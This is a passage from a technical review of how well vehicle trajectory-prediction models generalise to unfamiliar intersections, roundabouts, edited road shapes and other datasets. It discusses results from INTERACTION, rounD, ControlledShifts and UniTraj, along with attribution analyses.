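| OF (roundabout) | 10,839 | 84 | 56 | 75 | 38 | 37 | **46** |

The models' average miss rate is 22% at the location where they were trained and 60% elsewhere. The model trained at GL has a miss rate of 27% there, 42% at the other intersection and 62% at the American roundabout. Comparing one model across sites mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with the difficulty of each site, so it is fairer to compare different models at the same site. On the recordings from MA, the model trained there has a miss rate of 20%, while the other five range from 38% to 70%.

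The type of road explains only part of this, since the MA model has a much higher miss rate at the other intersection (64%) than at the American roundabout (34%). The two expressway sites share one base map, so an unfamiliar road layout cannot explain why the ZS0 model misses 37% at ZS2 and the ZS2 model misses 72% at ZS0. The cars are on different parts of that map and move differently, since those on the ramp have to merge.

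At the German roundabout, the home model has a miss rate of 46%, higher than the model from GL (40%) or the model from FT (43%). Lu and colleagues attribute this to the small training set and the larger share of pedestrians and cyclists. The second explanation is weak, because the German training data has 5.7 pedestrians and cyclists per 100 vehicles, only slightly more than the 4.9 at FT, where the home model's miss rate is just 21%.

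The small training set is a better explanation, since GL has twelve times as many examples and FT nine times as many. A large amount of data from elsewhere can apparently make up for a lack of local data, but not always. The MA model had more than four times as many examples as the German one and still missed 57%. The test set has only 1,999 examples, so the FT model's three-point lead is weak evidence.

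### How much VectorNet used the map

Lu and colleagues then asked which inputs the models relied on, using a method called integrated gradients. It compares the real input x with a baseline x′ in which the information is missing. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in m small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the model's score F reacts to a slight change in input i, and it multiplies the average reaction by the total change in that input:

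$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

With enough steps, the inputs' values add up to F(x) − F(x′), so each value can count as that input's share of the improvement over the baseline. For example, if the score is F = 3a + b and both inputs go from 0 to 1, a's value is 3 and b's is 1, or 75% and 25% of the improvement.

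The method comes from image classification, where F is the probability of the correct class and the baseline can be a black image. A forecaster has no such probability, so Lu and colleagues used the negative mean squared error of the predicted path as F. Zeros would also be a poor baseline for speed, since a speed of zero means the car has stopped. Lu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for speeds, headings and coordinates, and zeros only for labels such as the type of line.

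Lu and colleagues used recordings from intersection GL to compare the model trained on expressway ZS2, which had the highest average miss rate, with the model trained on roundabout FT, which had the lowest. At GL, the expressway model missed 89% of cases and the roundabout model missed 53%. For the expressway model, 68% of the attribution went to the car's own track, 28% to other road users and 4% to the map. For the roundabout model, the shares were 58%, 26% and 16%. Lu and colleagues conclude that, because expressway traffic is simple, the model trained on it predicted that a car would continue its past motion and follow its neighbours, and did not use the map when the map was needed.

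This is plausible, but the shares do not prove it. The two models also differ in their training data, since FT provided more than twice as many examples and a different kind of traffic. Shares are hard to interpret when inputs work together. For a score F = a·b, each input receives 50%, although removing either one would reduce the score to zero. A larger share also does not necessarily mean that the model uses the input better. In one failure that Lu and colleagues describe, the stop lines of an intersection received high attribution in the expressway model, but it still predicted badly because its training data contained none.

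They call that failure ineffectiveness and describe two others. "Blindfold" means that a model relies too heavily on a few inputs. The model from the German roundabout put most of its weight on a car's own track and did not account for a possible left turn within the roundabout. "Disregard" means that a model gives too little weight to something that was present in its training data. The model from GL gave little weight to the road border at MA and much to an irrelevant car, so its predicted turn went in the right direction but left the lane. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that attribution can show whether a model gives weight to the relevant inputs, but not how it uses them to produce a path.

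A more direct test is to change the traffic and see how the forecast changes. *Vectorized Scenario Description and Motion Prediction for Scenario-Based Testing* (2023) trained VectorNet on 2,000 controlled examples in which a car both followed another car and kept to its lane. In a test of lane keeping alone, the model predicted the car's sideways movement mainly from the other car's path rather than the lanes. The other car's path had always matched the lanes during training, so the model had not needed to use the lanes. It handled all the situations once its training data included 2,000 examples of each. This result supports Lu and colleagues' reading of the expressway model, because neighbouring cars on an expressway also nearly always move along the lanes.

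### From one roundabout to another

*Exploring rounD Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, 2024) repeats this kind of test using only roundabouts. The rounD dataset contains overhead recordings of German roundabouts, which Zhang sorted into four layouts, each named after its first recording. Type 0 has a single lane at every entry and exit. Type 1 has spiral lanes that drivers must choose before they enter. Types 2 and 9 have the same topology and differ only in rotation and scale. The forecaster received 1 s of tracks without a map and predicted the next second. The table gives its average error in metres.

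| Trained on | Records (million) | Type 0 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 0.3 | **0.81** | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Type 1 | 0.1 | 1.08 | **0.87** | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| Type 2 | 1.7 | 1.34 | 1.23 | **0.28** | 0.79 |
| Type 9 | 3.3 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.57 | **0.16** |

The home model has the lowest error in every column, though at type 1 its lead is only 0.01 m. The home errors fall steadily as the amount of training data grows, so the low error of 0.16 m for type 9 is probably due more to the 3.3 million records than to the roundabout. But the amount of data does not explain the results on type 0, where the type 9 model had a higher error than the type 0 model (1.12 m against 0.81 m) despite having eleven times as much data. This is the opposite of the result at INTERACTION's German roundabout.

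Types 2 and 9 may be the same roundabout. Other work on rounD lists three roundabouts, and these two types differ only in rotation and scale, as would be expected if a drone had filmed one roundabout from two positions. If so, the rise in error from 0.16 m to 0.79 m when the type 2 model is tested on type 9 would reflect differences in the recordings more than in the road.

The forecaster's errors were also large in absolute terms. For the circling car in the example above, straight-line extrapolation has an average error of about 0.7 m over the first second, which is lower than the errors of the home models for types 0 and 1. The pattern in the table is therefore more informative than its values in metres.

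Carrasco and colleagues tested transfer between intersections and roundabouts, using inD and rounD. Their model predicted 3.2 s ahead. These are the average and final errors in metres:

| Trained on | Tested on inD (intersections) | Tested on rounD (roundabouts) |
|---|---|---|
| inD | 0.33 / 0.52 | 1.38 / 3.45 |
| rounD | 0.54 / 1.02 | 1.22 / 2.55 |

The model trained at intersections has a 35% higher final error on the roundabouts than the model trained there, and the model trained at roundabouts has a 96% higher final error on the intersections. Carrasco and colleagues take the small absolute errors on inD, the intersection dataset, as a sign that training on harder traffic carries over to easier traffic. But the relative increase is larger for the model trained at roundabouts, which may be partly because it had only half as many training sequences.

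The rounD average also combines opposite results for small and large roundabouts. On the smaller ones, the model trained at intersections did better than the model trained on roundabouts, but on the larger ones it did worse. Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to the straighter paths through small roundabouts. Cars can cross these almost as they would an ordinary intersection, so the shape of their path may matter more to a forecaster's accuracy than whether the location is classed as a roundabout.

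### Six intersections in three countries

A model trained at one intersection can do much worse at another, so the type of junction alone doesn't determine accuracy. Shao and colleagues compared the Tianjin intersection with five from INTERACTION, four in the United States and one in Bulgaria. They trained a separate GRIP++ model on each and tested it on all six, predicting 3 s of motion from the previous 3 s. On the Tianjin recordings, the model trained there had an average error of 0.41 m. The models from the other five intersections had errors 95% to 265% higher, or roughly 0.8 m to 1.5 m. Averaging the output of five models trained at the same site helped in many cases, but the worst of these groups still had an error 221% above that of the Tianjin group.

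Road users move differently from site to site. Many in Tianjin stand still at a red light, while speeds and accelerations are higher at GL and MA. This fits the test results, in which Tianjin was the easiest site to predict and GL and MA were the hardest. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) also found a link between speed and error across 552 pairs of training and test datasets. The ratio of the mean speeds of the two datasets in a pair alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the error.

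The models trained on data from Tianjin and GL transferred best, which Shao and colleagues attribute to those sites' larger and more varied recordings. The model trained on the Bulgarian site's data transferred worst. That site had the least data, and its recordings came from roadside cameras, which are probably noisier than drone footage. The poor result may therefore have little to do with Bulgarian roads or drivers.

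### The same intersection at another hour

Any two places differ in both their roads and their traffic. To compare different traffic on the same roads, Yan, Li and colleagues, in *INT2*, recorded 16 intersections in one large city with sensors on poles. They counted the interactions in each one-minute segment and labelled the 40% with the most as rush hour. Most of these segments fall between 7 and 9 in the morning or 5 and 8 in the evening. They trained the forecaster M2I to predict 8 seconds ahead on data from one period and tested it on both.

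For pairs of vehicles, it made little difference whether the model trained on quiet or rush hours. On quiet-hour recordings, the final error was 5.38 m after training on quiet hours and 5.44 m after training on rush hours, a rise of 1%. On rush-hour recordings, it was 4.70 m after training on rush hours and 4.84 m after training on quiet hours, a rise of 3%. In Tianjin, by contrast, a change of intersection roughly doubled the error or increased it further.

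Errors changed more in encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. On quiet-hour recordings, training on rush hours raised the final error from 10.09 m to 12.33 m for vehicles and from 2.23 m to 2.56 m for pedestrians. Yan and colleagues suggest that how cautiously or aggressively people behave depends on the hour and on whether they are driving or walking. In their example scenes, models trained on quiet hours predicted longer and faster paths.

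The effect is not consistent, however. On rush-hour recordings, the model trained on quiet hours predicted the vehicles in these encounters slightly better than the model trained on rush hours, with an error of 9.60 m against 10.12 m. M2I also has a second stage, which predicts the path of the road user who yields from the path of the one who goes first. In that stage, training on the other time of day raised the error for vehicles by 2% on quiet-hour recordings and 11% on rush-hour recordings, the reverse of the pattern in the first stage. Time of day clearly can matter at a fixed site, but the INT2 results vary too much to give a single figure for its effect.

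### Training at several sites

Most of the tests so far use models trained at a single site, so both the unfamiliar test site and the narrow training data could affect the results. Ranjan, Kumik and colleagues (2026) began to separate these two factors in *PhaseShift*, using five intersections with traffic lights in Florida. For each intersection, they trained a local model on 100,000 examples from that site and another model on 400,000 examples from the other four. They also trained one model on all 500,000 examples. The table gives the final error in metres after 10 s for the best of six paths.

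| Site | Signal cycles in the local training data | Local model | Model from the other four sites | Model from all five sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19 | 5.11 | 2.80 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 22 | 4.45 | 3.74 | 4.06 |
| 9 | 28 | 6.40 | 7.78 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 43 | 3.93 | 3.56 | 3.06 |
| 22 | 6 | 4.56 | 3.29 | 2.69 |

At four of the five sites, the model that had never trained there was more accurate than the local one. Site 22 is in a different part of Florida from the others, and its local model trained on only 19 minutes of traffic. At 2 s, however, the local model was more accurate everywhere except at site 8, and the median final error of the models from elsewhere was 42% higher. Lu and colleagues' forecasts covered 3 s, so the two studies agree when they forecast over similar time spans.

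The local models probably failed at 10 s because their data were so narrow. Even a large number of overlapping examples contains few independent events when they all come from less than an hour and a half of traffic. The models also learned to predict only 2 s ahead, so to reach 10 s they had to use their own predictions as input, and small errors could build up. At sites 7 and 22, they did worse than a standard car-following formula.

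Since the models trained on other sites had four times as much data, Ranjan and colleagues ran another test at site 7 with the total held at 100,000 examples. Replacing 20,000 local examples with examples from the other four sites reduced the final error from 5.11 m to 2.13 m after 10 s, and from 0.51 m to 0.43 m after 2 s. More varied data therefore helped even when the number of examples stayed the same, although the added examples also covered many more signal cycles.

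The tests behind these results made transfer to new sites somewhat easier. During each forecast, the surrounding traffic and the signals followed the recording, so the models received information about the future that a vehicle on the road would not have. Ranjan and colleagues also built each test site's lane geometry from earlier tracks recorded there and used local validation data to choose which version of each model to test. They trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

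Site 9 is the exception for forecasts 10 s ahead. It is the smallest and quietest of the five sites, and its traffic lights are green for an average of 46% of the time, compared with 20% to 28% elsewhere. The model trained on the other four sites had a final error 22% higher than the local model's. Further training on 1,000 examples from site 9 reduced that error from 7.78 m to 5.93 m, below the error of the local model trained on 100,000 examples.

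## What an unfamiliar road shape costs by itself

Measuring how much an unfamiliar road shape alone increases forecast error requires changing the road while keeping the drivers, sensors and map format the same. At most of the sites compared so far, the drivers and traffic changed along with the road, and a new city can also bring different sensors and another map format. The INT2 recordings kept the intersections fixed and varied the traffic.

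Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of road shape in two ways. One is to bend the road in a recorded scene. This gives exact control over the road, but nobody drove the new bend, so the right forecast has to be inferred. The other is to sort the scenes of one dataset by road layout and keep some layouts out of training. All the driving is real, but traffic on the withheld roads may also differ from traffic on the training roads.

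### Bending the road ahead of the car

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2022) introduced the editing method in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, but Not Everywhere*. They first rotate the scene so that the car faces along the x axis. They then move every map point sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is:

$$(x,\ y) \rightarrow (x,\ y + f(x - b))$$

The function f is zero for negative values and b is 5 m, so the road behind the car and the first 5 m ahead of it stay as they were. A single turn uses

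$$f_{\text{turn}}(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u < 0 \\ a\,u^{c} & 0 \le u \le \ell \\ a\,\ell^{c} + a\,c\,\ell^{c-1}(u - \ell) & u > \ell \end{cases}$$

In a single turn, the road curves over a length ℓ and then continues straight in its new direction. A double turn, $f_{\text{turn}}(u) - f_{\text{turn}}(u - d)$, bends the road one way and then back, so it ends up parallel to its old course. A ripple road, $A(1 - \cos 2\pi k u)$, swings from side to side. All three edits change the shape of the lanes but not how they connect (their topology).

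In one of the paper's illustrations, ℓ is 10 m, a is 0.002 and c is 3. The road shifts 2 m sideways over the length of the curve and then runs at 31 degrees to its original direction. At a point 30 m ahead of the car, the lane is 11 m from its original position.

A bend is a fair test only if a driver could take it at the car's speed. Bahari and colleagues therefore calculate the highest speed at which the tyres would still grip:

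$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here μ is the friction coefficient, which they set to 0.7, g is gravitational acceleration, and R is the smallest radius on the edited road. In the illustrated turn, R is about 13 m and the limit is 34 km/h. If the car was going faster than the limit, they slow down its past track. The track keeps its shape because it lies on the unedited part of the road, so it contains almost no sign of the bend.

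They tested three learned forecasters, all trained on Argoverse 1. LaneGCN uses a lane graph, WIMP applies attention to the map, and DATF has a training objective that discourages off-road paths. The fourth model is rule-based and follows the centre of the lane. For each scene and model, they searched through different edits and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the forecast left the road, counting one path per scene.

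| Model | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every learned model, more than 60% of the scenes can be edited so that the forecast leaves the road. Many of the remaining scenes could hardly have produced a failure, for example because the car was standing still. Bahari and colleagues report in their supplement that LaneGCN's figure rises to 81% when such scenes are excluded. Adding a merging lane, which changes the road's topology, caused failures in only 14% of scenes.

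These are worst cases, because the search picks the most damaging edit for each scene. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) instead averaged over all types and strengths of edit. Their off-road score adds up how far the predicted points lie outside the drivable area, including a safety margin. On Argoverse 2, the edits raised the score from 0.30 to 1.19 for the forecaster AutoBot and from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer. The edits are therefore harmful on average too, though these scores can't be converted into a percentage of scenes.

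The failures do not depend on tailoring the edit to one model. When Bahari and colleagues tested the other two models on the edited scenes where LaneGCN had failed, WIMP's forecasts left the road in 61% of them and DATF's in 82%. HPTR, a newer transformer, did no better. Editing 100 scenes from Argoverse 2 raised the share of its forecasts that left the road from 1.5% to 66%, according to Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*.

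In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) also measured the loss of accuracy in metres. They bent the car's recorded future path along with the road and treated the result as the true path. LaneGCN's average error for the best of six predicted paths was 0.65 m on the original roads, 2.06 m on single turns, 2.37 m on double turns and 3.09 m on ripple roads. The bent path is only a guess at what the driver would have done, but that alone is unlikely to explain errors three to five times as large.

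### Whether such roads exist

The lane follower's perfect score shows that a car can drive the edited roads without leaving them. The roads may still look unlike any real road, in which case a forecaster's failure on them would matter little.

Bahari and colleagues searched OpenStreetMap for real roads similar to those in their edited scenes. They cut out 20,000 random squares, each 200 m wide, from each of four places: New York, Paris, Hong Kong and one they call New Mexico, although the coordinates they give are in Mexico City. They used LaneGCN's map encoder to turn each square into 128 numbers. For a given edited scene, they retrieved the ten squares with the most similar numbers and ran the forecaster on them. Its predictions left the road in examples from all four places.

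These matches show that some real roads cause the same failure, but not how many, because the paper reports no failure rate for the retrieved roads. The forecast stays on the road in five of the nine retrieved examples in the supplement, but the authors selected those examples, so they don't give a rate either. The search also measured similarity with LaneGCN's encoder, so a retrieved road may resemble the edited one only in the features that LaneGCN extracts.

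Two details of the method also make the edited scenes somewhat artificial. First, it moves points only sideways, which narrows a slanted road. In the illustrated turn, a 3.5 m lane shrinks to 3.0 m, which makes it slightly easier for a forecast to leave the road. Second, its speed limit assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7, which allows a car to corner close to the limit of its grip, while most drivers corner far more gently. If a car approaches a tight bend at 34 km/h without braking, that is some evidence that it will go straight.

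The edits are therefore good evidence that forecasters can fail because of road shape alone, but the 66% is not an estimate of how often LaneGCN would fail in a new city.

### Why the forecasts leave the road

Bahari and colleagues suggest that the past track is usually enough to predict the future in the training data, so the models have little need to learn from the map. On the edited roads, the past track is no longer enough. Models that generate simulated traffic can make the same mistake. In *Path Diffuser* (2025), vehicles generated by one version of the model often continued straight ahead when the map had a new bend.

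The past track does not seem to be the whole problem, because a model trained without it did worse on double turns. Hallgarten and colleagues measured the total probability that LaneGCN gave to off-road paths on these turns. It was 63.9% for the normal model and 68.6% for the model trained without the car's past track. Hiding the track in half of the training examples lowered it only to 59.6%.

On the original roads, the model without a past track gave off-road paths a probability of 1.0%, compared with 14.5% for a formula that extends the car's motion in a straight line. It probably followed the map there, but what it had learned about familiar roads did not carry over to the new bends. Reliance on the past track may contribute to the failures, but it can't fully explain them.

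Bahari and colleagues reduced LaneGCN's off-road forecasts by training it further on a mixture of original and edited scenes. With the edits at full strength, the share of scenes in which at least one edit caused an off-road forecast fell from 66% to 46%, and the share of predicted points off the road fell from 23% to 14%. Accuracy on the original scenes did not change. However, the same three functions generated both the training and test bends, so the improvement may not extend to other shapes.

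Changing the training objective can reduce off-road predictions even without training on edited scenes. Forecasters usually learn only from the predicted path closest to the true one, which leaves the other paths largely uncorrected. Rahimi and Alahi added a penalty for every predicted path that leaves the road. On edited Argoverse 2 scenes, this lowered Wayformer's off-road score from 4.16 to 1.69, but AutoBot's only from 1.19 to 1.01.

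### Withholding layouts from one dataset

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that uses only real roads and real driving, built from about 45,000 scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Its test for road layout, Environments, converts each scene's map into a graph of nodes and connections, then summarises the graph with NetLSD (Tsitsulin, Mottin and colleagues, 2018).

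NetLSD is based on how heat would spread through the graph. Suppose that one node starts with a unit of heat, which flows along the connections. The method calculates how much is still at that node after time t, and adds up the results for all possible starting nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_{j} e^{-t\lambda_j}$$

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that depends only on which nodes connect. Three nodes in a row have the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so h is 1.50 at t = 1. If all three connect to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and h is 1.45 because the heat spreads faster. The value of h reflects each node's immediate surroundings at small t and the whole layout at large t. The values of h at many times form the graph's signature.

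The standard form of this signature contains no coordinates, so a straight road and a winding one have the same signature if their nodes connect in the same way. Environments therefore mainly tests unfamiliar topology, while the edited scenes test unfamiliar curves.

Navarro and colleagues grouped the signatures into ten clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. To decide which clusters to withhold, they used the silhouette score. For a scene with an average distance p to the others in its cluster and q to those in the nearest other cluster, the score is

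$$s = \frac{q - p}{\max(p, q)}$$

A score near 1 means that the cluster is compact and far from the rest. The researchers used the clusters with the highest scores, about 15% of all scenes, as the test set. As a control, they also split the same 45,000 scenes at random.

The table gives the minFDE in metres for the best of six paths. The "Naive" model receives only the past track of the vehicle it predicts, without a map or neighbours.

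| Model | Parameters (million) | Random split, test | Familiar layouts | Withheld layouts | Change between layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6 | 10.69 | 8.04 | 7.68 | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.53 | 3.46 | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 4.33 | 3.88 | 4.56 | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 2.93 | +8.0% |
| MTR | 27.2 | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.49 | +7.6% |

The average rise is 13.0%, compared with 0.6% between validation and test data under the random split. Without the Naive model, the average rise is 17.4%. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) found a similar range in an earlier test with clustered Argoverse roads, from 5.3% for LaneGCN to 14.5% for the forecaster HiVT.

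The larger models had smaller losses, but four models with different designs are too few to show that size is the reason. AutoBot's loss of 36.6% may not be typical of its design, because this version may not have trained properly. Its brier-minFDE is always 0.69 higher than its minFDE, which is exactly the penalty for giving all six paths the same probability. Its average error under the random split, 2.45 m, is also almost as large as its final error, while Wayformer's average error is less than half its final error.

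### Unfamiliar but simpler roads

According to Navarro and colleagues, the withheld roads are mostly long, parallel corridors with few crossings, where vehicles drive straight ahead. The dense junctions, which are harder, remain in the training data. This follows from the choice of clusters, since simple corridors resemble each other and so form a compact group.

The Naive model's error falls by 4.6% on these roads. Because it has no map, an unfamiliar layout can affect it only through how vehicles move, so the lower error suggests that movement there is slightly easier to predict. The models that receive a map still do worse. A forecaster can therefore lose accuracy on an unfamiliar road even when the road isn't difficult. For example, one trained on complicated junctions can do worse on a plain straight road because its training included too few straight roads.

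If the Naive model's change reflects how much easier the withheld scenes are, the other models' losses are larger than they look. Dividing by that change would raise MTR's loss from 7.6% to about 13% and AutoBot's from 36.6% to about 43%. This correction is rough because the Naive model's average error hardly changed and its miss rate rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Traffic on long corridors is often fast, so a small error in predicted speed becomes a large error in distance.

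Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per setting. The random split and the Environments split contain the same scenes overall, so the Naive model's error on a random sample should lie between 7.68 m and 8.04 m, its errors on the two groups of layouts, but it is 10.69 m. Road difficulty can't explain this, and the most likely reason is that one training run went better than the other. Wayformer shows the opposite pattern, with a lower error on the random sample than on either group of layouts. If chance in training can change a model's error this much, a difference of a few per cent between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

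Testing the randomly trained models on the same corridors would measure the effect of road shape more cleanly. The reverse split, training on corridors and testing on dense junctions, would also be useful. A model trained that way would probably lose far more than 13%, as the VectorNet model trained on an expressway did at intersections.

### Accuracy and stability

*ControlledShifts* includes two more tests, both about traffic. BackgroundAgents withholds the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and removes those road users before testing. EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes with the greatest potential for danger. The average minFDE rises by 21.1% in the first test and 10.9% in the second, so an unfamiliar layout increases the error about as much as these changes in traffic do.

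Navarro and colleagues combine the three tests into two scores. Both divide a reference error by the model's error, so higher is better:

$$r = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}} \cdot \frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

M is a set of five error measures, including minFDE, the miss rate and a collision rate. The reference is the Naive model's error in the same test for the quality score, and the evaluated model's own error under the random split for the stability score. For example, Wayformer's minFDE in Environments is a little over a third of the Naive model's, which gives it a quality score of 2.78. Its stability score on the same measure is 0.82. The table averages all five measures over the three tests.

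| Model | Quality | Rank | Stability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 2 | 0.84 | 5 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 3 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.77 | 4 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 5 | 1.03 | 1 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, although the formula allows a model to come first in both. A plausible reason is that a model that gains a lot from the map and the surrounding traffic can lose that gain when either becomes unfamiliar. The Naive model uses neither, so it has little such gain to lose. Ranking first in stability does not make it suitable for a vehicle, because its final error on the withheld layouts is still 69% higher than SceneTransformer's and more than twice that of every other model.

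The reversal also depends heavily on the Naive model's odd result under the random split, which gives it a stability of 1.19 in Environments, compared with 0.95 in each of the other two tests. Without Environments, the Naive model would fall from first place to fourth. Stability measures the loss on new roads only indirectly, because it includes the familiar scenes. For example, MTR scores slightly above 1 in Environments even though its minFDE is 7.6% higher on withheld layouts than on familiar ones.

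The ranking may not hold for full-scale systems. The 45,000 scenes are only part of the Waymo dataset, and Navarro and colleagues reduced MTR from 60 million parameters to 27 million to save computing power. More data would probably include more of the rare layouts, and a larger MTR might use them better or fit the common ones more closely.

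## Transfer between cities and between datasets

A forecaster that moves from Waymo's recordings to those of Argoverse 2 meets unfamiliar streets and drivers as well as a different way of recording them. *ControlledShifts* kept the recording constant by staying inside one dataset, but most tests of transfer change everything at once. Three causes can contribute to the transfer gap, which is the extra error of a model trained elsewhere compared with one trained in the test city or dataset:

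| Cause | Example | How a test can rule it out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different roads and driving | Left-hand traffic | Test in the training city | Recordings from the new place |
| Different recording and map conventions | Map points every 1 m instead of every 0.5 m | Change the city within one dataset | A common data format |
| Too little or too uniform training data | Few left turns among the training examples | Give all models equally many and equally varied examples | More varied recordings, from anywhere |

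The causes also interact. A model trained on few left turns may perform well in its training city, where such turns are rare, and poorly in a city with many. The drop in performance then comes from both the small number of training examples and the difference in roads, and no test could determine exactly how much each contributes.

### Three forecasters on three datasets

*UniTraj* tests every combination of three forecasters and three datasets: Argoverse 2, Waymo, and nuScenes, a smaller dataset from Boston and Singapore. Its software first converts all the data to one format. *UniTraj* leaves out details that only Waymo supplies, such as heights and vehicle sizes. Each model receives 2 seconds of past motion and predicts the next 6 seconds, for vehicles only. The map covers a radius of 100 m, with a point every 0.5 m.

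The table gives the brier-minFDE for the largest and the smallest of the three models, with results on the home dataset in bold.

| Trained on | Training examples | MTR: nuScenes | MTR: Argoverse 2 | MTR: Waymo | AutoBot: nuScenes | AutoBot: Argoverse 2 | AutoBot: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | **2.86** | 4.50 | 7.38 | **3.36** | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | **2.08** | 4.68 | 4.35 | **2.51** | 4.43 |
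| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | **2.13** | 3.73 | 3.23 | **2.47** |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 3.07 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

On Argoverse 2, MTR scores 2.08 when trained on the same dataset and 3.63 when trained on Waymo data, a rise of 75%. Almost all of the increase comes from the distance error (minFDE), which rises from 1.68 m to 3.14 m, while the probability penalty grows only from 0.40 to 0.49.

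AutoBot loses less accuracy than MTR in the same transfer. Its minFDE is 1.70 m when it is trained and tested on the same dataset, about the same as MTR's, and rises only to 2.41 m when it is trained on Waymo data instead. AutoBot is the smaller model, but in *ControlledShifts* the larger models lost less accuracy on unfamiliar layouts, so model size evidently doesn't determine how well a forecaster transfers.

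Transfer degrades pedestrian forecasts less than vehicle forecasts. When AutoBot is trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, its minFDE is 9% above the home model's for pedestrians and 42% above it for vehicles. In the other direction, the figures are 37% and 118%. This may be because much of the transfer gap comes from how vehicles use lanes, although pedestrians also cover less ground in 6 seconds.

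The common format removes the most obvious differences in recording. Differences in the spacing of map points probably never distorted the shape of the road much. On a curve with a radius of 15 m, a straight segment between points 1 m apart deviates from the true curve by less than 1 cm. A network might still react to segments of an unfamiliar length. The conversion prevents that, but it cannot remove tracking errors or undo each company's choice of scenes.

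In *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction* (2022), Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues had earlier tested how well two leading forecasters transfer between Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and *Shifts* (2021), a dataset of 600,000 scenes from Yandex's self-driving fleet. They wanted to find out which dataset best represents real driving and therefore best prepares a model for the others. *UniTraj* credits them with showing a gap between datasets but says they explain little about what causes it.

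Newer designs still perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *RetroMotion* (2025), trained on Waymo data and tested on Argoverse 2, has a brier-minFDE of 3.51, between MTR and AutoBot. Its miss rate of 0.31 is well below the 0.40 to 0.45 of *UniTraj*'s three Waymo-trained models, and close to the 0.30 of MTR trained on Argoverse 2 itself. But its minFDE is 2.84 m, so its predictions must be far off when it misses. On V2X-Seq, which combines recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors, *RetroMotion* has a minFDE of 1.56 m over 5 seconds, compared with 1.95 m for a Waymo-trained Wayformer. The comparison includes no model trained on V2X-Seq, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy either model loses in the transfer.

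### Equal amounts of data

Waymo supplied 56 times as many examples as nuScenes, which could explain why models trained on Waymo transfer better. *UniTraj* therefore repeated the test for AutoBot with 30,000 random examples from each dataset.

| Trained on | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | **3.38** | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | **2.90** | 5.07 |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | **3.22** |
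| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

When both models train on 30,000 examples, the Waymo model still scores 39% worse on Argoverse 2 than the local one, compared with 29% worse when both use their full datasets. Training on 60 times as many Waymo examples lowers its score from 4.04 to 3.23 (lower is better), but the local model reaches 2.90 with only 30,000. At the Florida intersections, models trained on other sites usually beat the local one at 10 s. However, the local data there came from very short recordings at a single junction, while the 30,000 Argoverse 2 examples come from six cities.

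Waymo is still the best training source when the datasets are the same size, and *UniTraj* attributes this to its variety. Left and right turns are about twice as common in Waymo as in nuScenes and Argoverse 2. *UniTraj* also measures how hard each case is by the final error of a Kalman filter, a standard formula used here to extend the past motion in a straight line. That error is below 10 m in about 24% of cases in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

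Variety in this sense only partly explains how well a dataset transfers. Argoverse 2 has an even larger share of easy cases than nuScenes, but the model trained on it does better on Waymo's recordings, scoring 5.07 against 6.88 for the nuScenes model (lower is better). One possible reason is that Argoverse 2 covers six cities and nuScenes only two, so the roads in Argoverse 2 may vary more even if the driving on them is no harder to predict.

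### Pooling datasets

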